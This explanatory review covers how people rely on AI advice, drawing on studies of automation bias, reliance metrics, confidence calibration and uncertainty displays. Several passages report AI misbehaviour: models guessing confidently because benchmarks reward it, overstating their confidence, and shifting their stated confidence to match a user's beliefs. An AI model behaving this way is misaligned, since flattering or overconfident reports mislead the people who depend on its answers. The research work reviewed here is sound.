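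Their measure of automation bias is a ratio of two odds, where the odds of an outcome are the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number in which it does not. The odds that a person gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one are divided by the odds that the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice. The examiner gives up a right answer in 11.25 claims out of 100 and keeps one in 3.75, so her score is (11.25 ÷ 88.75) ÷ (3.75 ÷ 96.25), or about 3.3. A score well above 1 indicates automation bias. A similar ratio for self-anchoring bias divides the odds of keeping a wrong answer despite right advice by the odds of switching to the right answer. Her score on that is about 0.3, so she does not tend to keep her wrong answers when the AI is right.

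Campagner and colleagues applied these measures to four medical studies, two of which show that how often doctors agree with an AI reveals little about how much it influences or helps them. In one, 12 radiologists looked for knee injuries in MRI scans, and in the other, seven orthopaedic doctors looked for spinal fractures in X-rays. The final answers matched the AI's 71% of the time in the MRI study and 72% in the X-ray study. But the radiologists rarely changed their minds, and had a self-anchoring score of 6.94, compared with 0.20 for the orthopaedic doctors. The AI's help halved the odds of an error in the X-ray study and hardly changed them in the MRI study. The X-ray result is based on only 12 images, so the size of that benefit is quite uncertain.

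This family also uses the cases that Schemmer and colleagues leave out. Campagner and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if the AI and the person give the same right answer and the person becomes more confident, or if both are wrong and the person becomes less confident. These changes seem worth recording, since a doctor who begins to doubt a wrong diagnosis may order another test. The names are less helpful, because someone who drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one is said to show "beneficial overreliance", although they have not relied on the AI too much in any ordinary sense.

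### How often people follow the AI, and when

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that the simple view can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person. The examiner does better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. That suggests she underrelies on it, because she would do better by following it every time. Yet 21.25 of her 27.5 errors come from accepting wrong answers and only 6.25 from rejecting right ones, which on the simple view suggests that she overrelies. Guo and colleagues found both patterns together in published experiments.

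They resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses the occasions. In their framework, the final decision is a choice between two recommendations, the person's own first answer and the AI's. The reliance level is the probability (Pr) that the person chooses the AI's answer, given that the two differ:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer, given that AI's answer ≠ person's first answer)

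The examiner's reliance level is 75%. To find out what it should be, Guo and colleagues imagine a rational chooser who sees the case and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information. They then compare several scores, which in this example award one point for each correct decision, though the method can also penalize some errors more than others.

The rational baseline is the best score someone could get by either always or never following the AI. Here it is 75, which comes from always following it.

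The rational benchmark is the score of the rational chooser, who decides case by case whether to follow the AI or the examiner. Suppose the AI also reports whether it is confident. In the 40 disagreements, it is confident 20 times and right in 18 of them. It is unsure the other 20 times and right in 7, so the examiner is right in 13. The rational chooser follows the AI when it is confident and the examiner when it is not. Together with the 50 correct answers from cases where the two agree, this gives a score of 50 + 18 + 13 = 81. The chooser follows the AI in 20 of the 40 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 50%.

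The difference between benchmark and baseline, which Guo and colleagues write as Δ, is 6 points. Given what the chooser can see, combining the person's and the AI's answers can add at most 6 points to the score of the better one alone. A chooser who always knew which of them was right would score 90, but the AI's confidence does not provide enough information to do that.

At 75%, the examiner overrelies on the AI by this definition. Guo and colleagues also want to know what the overreliance costs, since a wrong level may cost a lot or nothing. (If a person and an AI were equally accurate and nobody could tell their good answers from their bad ones, every level would give the same score.) So they ask how well the rational chooser would do if forced to follow the AI as often as the examiner does. Following it in 30 disagreements means taking all 20 of its confident answers and 10 of its unsure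 ones, for an expected score of 50 + 18 + 3.5 + 6.5 = 78. The examiner's loss then splits into two parts:

- Reliance loss = (benchmark − score of the rational chooser at the person's reliance level) ÷ Δ = (81 − 78) ÷ 6 = 3/6, or 0.5.
- Discrimination loss = (score of the rational chooser at the person's reliance level − person's actual score) ÷ Δ = (78 − 72.5) ÷ 6 = 5.5/6, or about 0.92.

The two add up to more than 1 because the examiner scores below the baseline. Most of her loss comes from choosing the wrong claims on which to follow the AI. If she were advised to trust it less and cut her reliance to the "appropriate" 50%, but still ignored its confidence, her expected score would fall from 72.5 to 70. Following it every time would raise her score to 75, and following it only when it is confident would raise it to 81. She therefore cannot recover even the 3 points of reliance loss until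 she can tell the claims apart.

Schemmer and colleagues' measures also show the difference, but less clearly. The rational chooser has a relative AI reliance of 18 ÷ 25, or 0.72, and a relative self-reliance of 13 ÷ 15, or 0.87. The examiner's relative AI reliance is slightly higher, at 0.75, so a study that reported only that rate would rank her above the rational chooser, who gets 8.5 more claims right. Relative self-reliance shows what the examiner is doing wrong, but neither rate shows how many more claims she gets wrong as a result.

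Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations of the AI's answers did not improve performance further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed the AI too often, but found that this explained little of the loss in performance, nearly all of which came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

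Another experiment, by Lai and Tan, used hotel reviews and an AI that consistently outperformed the participants. Even someone who chose rationally between the two would have gained very little from the participants' answers, so it was a poor test of whether people and AI could do better together.

In the remaining study, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's came closer to the appropriate level of reliance than those who saw the AI's answer at once, but they were slightly worse at distinguishing defendants who would be arrested again from those who would not. Experiments that measure reliance by asking for a first answer may therefore change how people rely on the AI, and their results may not carry over to products that show the AI's answer immediately.

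The benchmark is easy to calculate for the examiner because the example supplies the odds, but real data rarely do. If every case is different, researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound, which assumes the rational chooser could have known the recorded outcomes, and a lower bound, which groups similar cases together. Their main results use the upper bound, although they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions. For the examiner, the upper bound could be as high as 90 instead of 81. The discrimination losses Guo and colleagues report are therefore probably larger than what participants could have recovered using the information on the screen.

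Campagner and colleagues say this framework ignores the rejection of wrong advice. That seems mistaken, since the rational chooser rejects the AI's advice whenever the person's own answer is more likely to be right. Guo and colleagues acknowledge more serious limits. A person estimating a price can choose a figure between their own and the AI's, which the framework does not allow. Discrimination loss also does not distinguish misjudging the AI from misjudging oneself. And the framework needs a way to score each decision, which open-ended problems may not have.

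### When the AI improves

The appropriate level of reliance depends on how good the AI is. Suppose the insurer replaces its AI twice, but the examiner is still right about 65 claims on her own and still follows the AI in 75% of disagreements.

| | First AI | Second AI | Third AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 58 | 62 |
| Only the AI right | 25 | 27 | 30 |
| Only the examiner right | 15 | 7 | 3 |
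| Neither right | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| AI right in disagreements when confident | 18 of 20 | 24 of 26 | 27 of 28 |
| AI right in disagreements when unsure | 7 of 20 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| Score from always following the AI | 75 | 85 | 92 |
| Rational benchmark | 81 | 87 | 92 |
| Appropriate reliance level | 50% | 76% | 100% |
| Examiner's expected score | 72.5 | 80 | 85.3 |

Her habit makes her overrely on the first AI, rely almost exactly the right amount on the second and underrely on the third. She still scores 7 points below the benchmark with the second AI because she follows it about as often as she should, but not always on the right claims. Even the third AI's unsure answers are right more often than hers, so she would do best by following it every time.

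At that point, some of the measures stop working. Guo and colleagues' two losses are undefined because they divide by Δ, which is zero. Under Schemmer and colleagues' definition, nobody's reliance on the third AI can be appropriate, because nobody choosing between the AI's answers and the examiner's can expect to outperform the AI.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically. A person working with an AI can outperform either one alone only when the AI is good enough to help but not so good that it would be better to bypass the person. This range narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's.

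Whether AI assistance helps also depends on the person's skill. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, the raters' unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as they gained practice. The best form of AI assistance, which had helped them earlier, then made no significant difference. Choosing between the human and AI answers according to confidence was still more accurate than either alone, at 90.3%.

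On other tasks, people now have much less to add. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions involving science, long documents and deception, among other things. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of the people was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong in 8.9% of cases. Choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy only 0.4 percentage points above the model's, to 69.3%.

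Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found results closer to the examiner's first table. They used 3,957 items from tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, and groups of three people 62.5%. Only the people were right in 12.7% of cases and only the model in 15.5%, so always picking the correct source when there was one would have given 78.0% accuracy. But when they tried 260 combinations of data and confidence measures, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

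One reason is that the models' stated confidence was a weak guide to whether their answers were right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right answer had the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Both studies probably overstate how often people can correct a current model. Shi and colleagues accepted only tasks on which their screening models scored below 70%. Xu and colleagues dropped a set of factual questions from their tests of combined judgement because GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of them correctly. If only accuracy counts, the appropriate level of reliance must often be close to 100% on tasks that models do well.

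Having a person review an AI's answers can still be useful. Accuracy counts every error equally, but wrongly accusing an honest family of fraud may be far worse than paying a small false claim. Guo and colleagues' method can give more harmful errors more weight, and the benchmark may then be higher than the score from always following the AI.

Xu and colleagues give further reasons, mainly for cases where one AI checks another. The checker may share the blind spots of the system it is checking, and someone may craft inputs to fool it. Whether a system is doing what people want also depends partly on people's values. Shi and colleagues found some support for the concern about blind spots. Their human raters' errors overlapped less with a model's errors than a second model's did, so a person's second opinion was more useful.

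Schemmer and colleagues add that people have a responsibility to oversee high-stakes decisions, regardless of how oversight affects the score. Campagner and colleagues want people to keep the skills needed for that oversight.

None of this is a reason for the examiner to overrule the third AI in a quarter of disagreements. She would do more good by thoroughly checking a sample of its decisions, looking into any claim where an error would be especially harmful, and watching for kinds of fraud the AI has never seen.

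### What the experiments can show

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour rather than their opinions of the AI. Only 22 of the 729 search results, covering work published from 2018 to 2025, met the review's criteria. Ten studies used the simple view, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used technology dominance. Studies that used the same approach also reported different combinations of measures, so it is hard to compare "appropriate reliance" across studies.

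The participants are a bigger problem. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly members of the public or online workers, and in nearly half the studies the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise. Seven studies used a simulated AI, and few tracked how people's reliance changed over time. Researchers therefore know a fair amount about how novices briefly using an unfamiliar AI treat it, but much less about the examiner, who has handled claims for years and uses the same AI every day.

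Hullman and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that researchers can call someone's decision flawed only if the experiment gave that person enough information to work out the best decision. They examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of these, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as overreliance. Only 10 of those 39 experiments gave participants enough information in at least one version, and only 7 did so in every version.

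In one of their examples, participants decide whether to book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. They know that the AI is 80% accurate and that each mistake will cost them 50 cents, but not how often flights are delayed. If half of all flights are delayed, most of the AI's warnings will be right, so it makes sense to follow them. But if delays are rare, most of the warnings may be false, and a sensible person would book anyway. Participants who can't tell which situation they are in have to guess, so a researcher who concludes that they relied on the AI too much or too little is partly measuring how well they guessed the delay rate.

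Many experiments also paid participants by one standard and judged them by another. Only 7 of the 39 clearly used the same scoring rule for both. A participant who earns a flat fee has little reason to check the AI's answers carefully, and accepting them unchecked may be a reasonable choice.

This standard is demanding, and the experiments that Hullman and colleagues examined are now several years old. Many findings remain valid under the standard. If researchers randomly give half their participants an AI and that half makes fewer errors, they can conclude that the AI helped, even if nobody knew how often flights were delayed. They need the extra information only to claim that the participants used the AI badly.

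## Why showing uncertainty should help, step by step

The insurance examiner loses most of her points because she cannot tell which of the AI's answers to doubt. The AI could help by showing how likely each answer is to be right. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) made the general case for this in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*. Most earlier work on transparency tried to explain why a model gave a particular answer. Bhatt and colleagues pointed out that such an explanation may not reveal whether the model is wrong or lacks the knowledge to answer, so they wanted developers to measure and show the model's uncertainty too. In their main example, a model estimates whether a patient has breast cancer. A doctor who can see that an estimate is uncertain can order another test before acting on it, and spend less time checking estimates that are more certain.

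The aim is for trust to follow the quality of each answer, which may mean less trust overall. For that to happen, several things have to go right in turn:

1. The model produces some signal of how likely its answer is to be right.
2. The signal is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones.
3. The figure or wording on the screen matches the signal.
4. The doctor notices it and reads it as its designers meant it.
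5. She compares it with her own chance of being right.
6. She can do something else if the answer looks doubtful.

If any of these fails, she will probably do what she would have done without the display, or do worse.

### Lack of knowledge and chance

A model can be uncertain because it lacks data or knowledge, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty. Breast cancer is more common in older people, so a hospital's records may include few young patients, leaving the model little basis for an estimate about a 28-year-old. More records of young patients would reduce this uncertainty. A model can also be uncertain because of chance or noise in the data, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. If a clinical test gives many false positives, two patients with identical results may differ in whether they have cancer. More records of the same kind would not help the model distinguish between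 them, though a better test might.

The doctor should respond differently in each case. If the uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's training data, she should consult someone with more experience, such as a specialist who has treated many young patients. If it comes from a noisy test, a colleague looking at the same result couldn't tell her more, so she should order a different test or choose a treatment plan that is acceptable either way.

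With chatbots, uncertainty often comes from the question itself. If someone asks for the right dose of a drug without mentioning that the patient is a child, the question has several right answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, count this as aleatoric uncertainty and recommend that the model decline to answer. When the model lacks knowledge, they recommend looking things up or further training. Declining seems too blunt for many cases. A chatbot can ask how old the patient is, and an uncertain answer can still be useful. For example, a forecast of a 50% chance of rain is a good reason to take an umbrella.

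The doctor cannot tell from a single figure such as "60%" which kind of uncertainty she faces. Developers can partly separate the two kinds by training several models and comparing their estimates, since the models tend to disagree most where data are sparse. Training several models is expensive, and Bhatt and colleagues found little research on whether decision-makers use the distinction.

### How to get a confidence figure from a language model

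A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each one a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the answer's probability is 0.72. Length alone lowers this probability, so researchers often use an average per token instead (here the square root of 0.72, or about 0.85). But both figures measure how likely the wording is, so a model that is equally likely to write "12 March" or "March 12" will give neither version a high probability, even if it gets the date right every time. Companies also often withhold token probabilities from outsiders.

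Another method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Anyone who saw all three would know not to believe any of them. However, ten answers cost about ten times as much as one, and a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all ten.

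The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any chatbot, but it is less clear what the number measures. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* describes two possibilities, that the number simply reflects the token probabilities or that it comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) states its claim in its title. If that claim is right, a model that has settled firmly on a wrong answer will tend to report high confidence in it.

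Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Ordinary users see only the text, so they depend on stated confidence and on hedges such as "I think". Both can change for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Models trained for conversation give higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to the same answer presented as the user's, and they may adjust their confidence to match the user's beliefs.

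### How to score it

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A reports 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 40 of them right. It reports 60% confidence on the other 50 and gets 20 right. Model B reports 60% confidence on every question.

| | Model A | Model B | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.24 | 0 |
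| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |

Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Model A is 10 points too confident in one group and 20 in the other, so its error is 15 points, or 0.15. Model B's calibration error is zero, though it helps a user as little as the X-ray model that always reported 75%. The result also depends on how the researcher groups the answers.

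The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. A model can minimise its expected score only by reporting its true chance of being right. Model A does slightly better here because its confidence figures are more informative, even though they are too high.

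AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong, so it comes closest to what the examiner needs. But it depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so it would not change if Model A reported 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 60%.

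The exact probabilities matter when someone uses them to set a threshold. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a hospital that sends a case to a doctor if the model's estimated chance of error is above 5%. An underconfident model would waste the doctor's time on cases it had right, while an overconfident one would leave patients with unreliable diagnoses that no doctor had checked.

### Why models guess

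Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that language models hallucinate (produce plausible falsehoods) because training and testing reward guessing. They argue this separately for each stage of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that producing valid statements is at least as hard, in a certain sense, as telling valid from invalid ones. Roughly, the model's error rate will be at least twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements if its own probabilities were used to sort them. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

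This does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would imitate its training text poorly. Pretrained models tend to be fairly well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests reward guessing. If a correct answer scores one point, a model with a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by declining to answer. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but it might still score "I don't know" below an answer with errors. Developers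 who want high scores therefore have a reason to produce models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the question. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above some threshold *t*, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 9 points for a target of 90%. They want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this, since a model that does well on a special test for hallucination will still score lower on all the other tests than a model that guesses.

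The argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but it is less good at explaining why their stated confidence is too high. When a test marks only whether the answer is right, a model could give its best guess and add that it was only 20% sure without losing marks, but it would gain none for stating its confidence accurately. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All gave results on dozens of tests, but none reported calibration.

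### How well current models do

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models decline to answer when guessing would lose points on average. They told ten models, mostly from 2025, that a right answer would earn 1 point, declining would earn 0, and a wrong answer would incur a penalty, which they varied up to 100 points. If the penalty is λ, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is Kalai and colleagues' rule rearranged. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models hardly ever declined, even when their own stated confidence was far below the threshold. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

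Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using the models' stated confidence, and scores improved a great deal. They take this as a sign that the stated confidence was useful and the models failed to act on it. But on the hardest test, every model still averaged below zero at high penalties, so declining every question would have scored higher. Much of the gain probably came just from answering less often.

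Newer models seem better at declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test by the company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Scores range from −100 to 100. Right answers raise a model's score and wrong answers lower it, but declining carries no penalty. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In a 2026 ranking by the company, GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

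On the company's current leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, at 79%, and a version of Gemini 4 has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, so this Gemini model nearly always declines to answer when it cannot answer correctly. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate in the earlier ranking, at 1%, which it can achieve by declining almost every question it would get wrong.

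Results for stated confidence are more mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence would give a Brier score of about 0.19, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than guessing this way, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Larger models beat smaller ones in the same family, but newer ones were not always better. Brier scores also depend on accuracy, so part of the gap between models comes from how many questions they got right.

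*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) compares two leading models on 41 questions about invented financial documents, each asked three times. When the models were given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, averaging 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Its confidence scores would have given a user almost no help in deciding which answers to check. Claude Fable 5 reported at least 90% confidence in 97 answers, averaging 94.5%, and 95% of those were right. Of the 20 answers where it reported between 80% and 89%, only 65% were right, so a user could check those first.

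Sánchez's automatic marking rejected some right answers, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million", so the true overconfidence is probably lower than these figures. But many wrong answers with high confidence remained under every marking method he tried.

High confidence can be reliable on some tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs and found none of them well calibrated overall. The best three had expected calibration errors of 0.12 or 0.13. But at GPT-5.2's highest confidence level, the gap between confidence and accuracy was only 0.008, so a user could reasonably skip some checks on those answers.

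A user also needs to know how reliable the figures are for the task at hand. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates both how trustworthy it is and how much the user trusts it, and warns the user if the two differ too much. Its estimate of its own trustworthiness started from a general benchmark, although the tasks were in hiring, finance and law. Ding and colleagues identified this as a flaw in their design. A confidence display validated only on general knowledge would have the same flaw.

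### When accurate confidence is worthless

Even a perfectly accurate confidence figure is useless if it never changes what the user should do. Suppose the examiner gets another AI, and they again disagree on 40 claims. The AI reports 70% confidence on 20 of them and is right on 14. It reports 55% on the other 20 and is right on 11, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones a little, with an AUROC of 0.58.

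If the examiner follows the AI every time, she gets 25 claims right. If she follows it only when it is confident and uses her own judgment when it is unsure, she gets 14 + 9 = 23. She gets two fewer right even though the display is accurate, because the AI is right more often than she is even on the claims where it is unsure. With the first AI, the same habit would have raised her score from 25 to 31.

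The display can become useful if she has another option, such as referring a claim to a senior colleague. Suppose a right decision earns 1 point, a referral earns 0, and the penalty for a wrong decision varies.

| Cost of a wrong decision | Always follow the AI | Follow it when confident, refer the rest | Refer everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 points | −5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 points | −20 | −4 | 0 |

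Under Wang and colleagues' formula, she should follow the AI only if it is at least 50%, 67% or 75% likely to be right, depending on how bad a mistake would be. The display changes her best choice only at the 67% threshold, because that is the only one between the AI's two figures. To know whether a confidence figure will help, a developer therefore has to know what users can do besides accept the answer, and how bad their mistakes would be.

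### What the user has to do with it

Many people have trouble understanding probabilities given as numbers. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in which 20% of German and American participants could not say whether 1%, 5% or 10% was the biggest risk of getting a disease. Words are easier to read but vaguer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%, and readers took it to mean about 60%. People also respond differently to an 80% chance of survival and a 20% chance of death, though the two mean the same thing. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving words and numbers together, describing both the good and the bad outcome, and using the same denominator throughout, so that people compare 2 in 100 with 10 in 100 instead of 1 in 50 with 1 in 10.

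Accurate information about uncertainty can also discourage people from using a model. In one of Bhatt and colleagues' examples, a model estimates a patient's cancer stage and shows a range that includes the true stage 95% of the time. For many healthy patients, the range would include early cancer, so doctors might decide that the model was too imprecise to be useful and always overrule it. A narrower range might be more useful to them, although it would include the true stage less often.

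A user who understands the figure still has to compare it with their own chance of being right. If an AI is 70% likely to be right about a rash, its answer may be worth following for a patient who would otherwise guess, but not for a dermatologist who is right about similar rashes 90% of the time. The comparison is hard because most people don't keep a record of their own accuracy, and their confidence in any one case may be as badly calibrated as the AI's.

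Finally, they need time and permission to act. The nurse with forty patients cannot investigate every answer marked "low confidence". If half the answers are marked that way, she will probably learn to ignore the label, as the operator with the unreliable alarm did.

### Judging by cues

The chain assumes that users think through the information they see, but they often don't. In their MATCH model, Liao and Sundar describe how users judge an AI system's trustworthiness. The system's underlying model (M) has attributes that make it more or less trustworthy, such as its accuracy and the purpose its developers built it for. Users cannot see these attributes directly. They see affordances (A), which are features such as answers, explanations and controls that provide trustworthiness cues (TC). Users may weigh a cue carefully or apply a heuristic (H), a mental shortcut such as "experts approved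 it, so it must be good". They are more likely to use shortcuts when they lack the knowledge or motivation to weigh the cue carefully.

In Liao and Sundar's example, an app called HealthChecker suggests diagnoses to a patient, Eric, and to his doctor, Jessie. Jessie can judge a diagnosis on its merits. Eric may believe it because he thinks machines are more reliable than people, or because it matches his own guess. An explanation may help Jessie find a mistake, while Eric may assume that any program that gives explanations must be good. The app's sleek design may also make him trust it.

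Bhatt and colleagues suggest that some users may take the mere presence of a confidence figure as a sign that the developers are honest. Seeing "62% confident" might then make these users trust an answer more, when the figure should have made them doubt it.

Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the developer uses it truthfully, it reflects something that makes the system trustworthy, and it leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust. The same explanation can therefore be warranted for Jessie but not for Eric. Their definition extends Jacovi and colleagues' idea of warranted trust by focusing on which displays are likely to produce that trust.

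A dishonest developer can easily fake some cues, for example by making an app print "97% sure" beside every diagnosis. Liao and Sundar therefore want the industry to favour cues that are harder to produce, such as thorough documentation, audit records and certification by established review boards. They borrow the idea from biology, where a signal tends to stay reliable if animals that lack the advertised quality cannot produce it. They admit that favouring such cues could put small companies at a disadvantage.

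However, a costly signal is informative only if it costs more to send when it is false, and a rich company with a poor model can afford good documentation. In Liao and Sundar's example, a certificate from the company's own review board also counts as a sound basis for Eric's trust. It is sound only if the board is willing to refuse a certificate, and Eric has no way of knowing whether it is.

The hardest evidence to fake for confidence figures would be a record, checked by outsiders, of how often answers at each confidence level were right on the task people use the system for. Eric would not have to study this record himself, because a regulator or an app store could act for him if an auditor found that only 70% of the app's "97% sure" diagnoses were correct.

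## Experiments with confidence scores and explanations in decision aids

An accurate, audited confidence figure is useful only if people act on it sensibly. Researchers have tested this mostly with decision aids, in which an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. Typically, people recruited online judge a series of cases, see the AI's recommendation for each, and can then change their answers. The researchers vary what else the screen shows and compare how often people follow right and wrong advice.

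### Stating the AI's overall accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each person judged 40 events, giving their own answer before seeing a model's prediction. Some people saw no figure for the model's accuracy, while others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in how people used them came from the accuracy figure.

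People switched to the model's answer more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching. Halfway through, everyone learned how well they had done and that the model had been right 80% of the time. After that, stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation. A bonus of 10 cents per correct answer made no detectable difference.

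In a further experiment with 1,042 people, the better the model had done in the first 20 cases, the more often people followed it in the next 20, whatever its stated accuracy. People gave this short record a lot of weight, even though a model that is right 80% of the time in the long run could easily get anywhere from 13 to 19 of 20 cases right.

Explaining an AI's accuracy with analogies did not make people's reliance on it more appropriate in two studies reported in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023). The analogies were meant to help people who might not understand what an accuracy figure means. In the first study, 281 people judged loan applications with an AI that was 75% accurate, and some also saw an analogy that explained this figure in more familiar terms. The second study, with 248 people, used analogies from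 several different domains. He and colleagues suspect that people understood the AI's accuracy well enough but overestimated their own. If so, people misjudge how the AI compares with them, and displaying its accuracy more clearly will not fix that.

### Showing confidence in each answer

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether showing a model's confidence in each answer helps people decide which answers to follow, which an overall figure cannot do. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. Each worker practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more, earning 5 cents for a right answer and losing 2 cents for a wrong one. Workers made their own prediction first, then chose between it and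 the model's. Half also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. These figures were accurate because the model was well calibrated.

Workers who saw the model's confidence scores switched to the model significantly more often when it was more than 80% confident, while those who saw no scores switched about equally often whether it was confident or not. This was true even for workers who had to decide whether to hand over a case without seeing the model's prediction.

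However, their final answers were no more accurate. Workers alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model did better at every level of confidence. When the model was confident, the workers had usually given the same answer already, so they had little to gain from switching. When it was unsure, the case was usually hard for the workers too, and their own answers were no better. The confidence scores, though accurate, therefore gave them no good reason to overrule the model. With only 36 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could also have missed a small gain.

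Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found a weaker effect with the speed-dating task. They showed people the model's overall accuracy as well as its confidence in each prediction. Confidence affected how likely people thought the model was to be right, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. This may be partly because the study compared people who had a model with generally high confidence to people who had one with generally low confidence, while each of Zhang and colleagues' workers saw the full range of confidence from one model. A score of 70% probably means more to someone who has just seen the same model report 95%.

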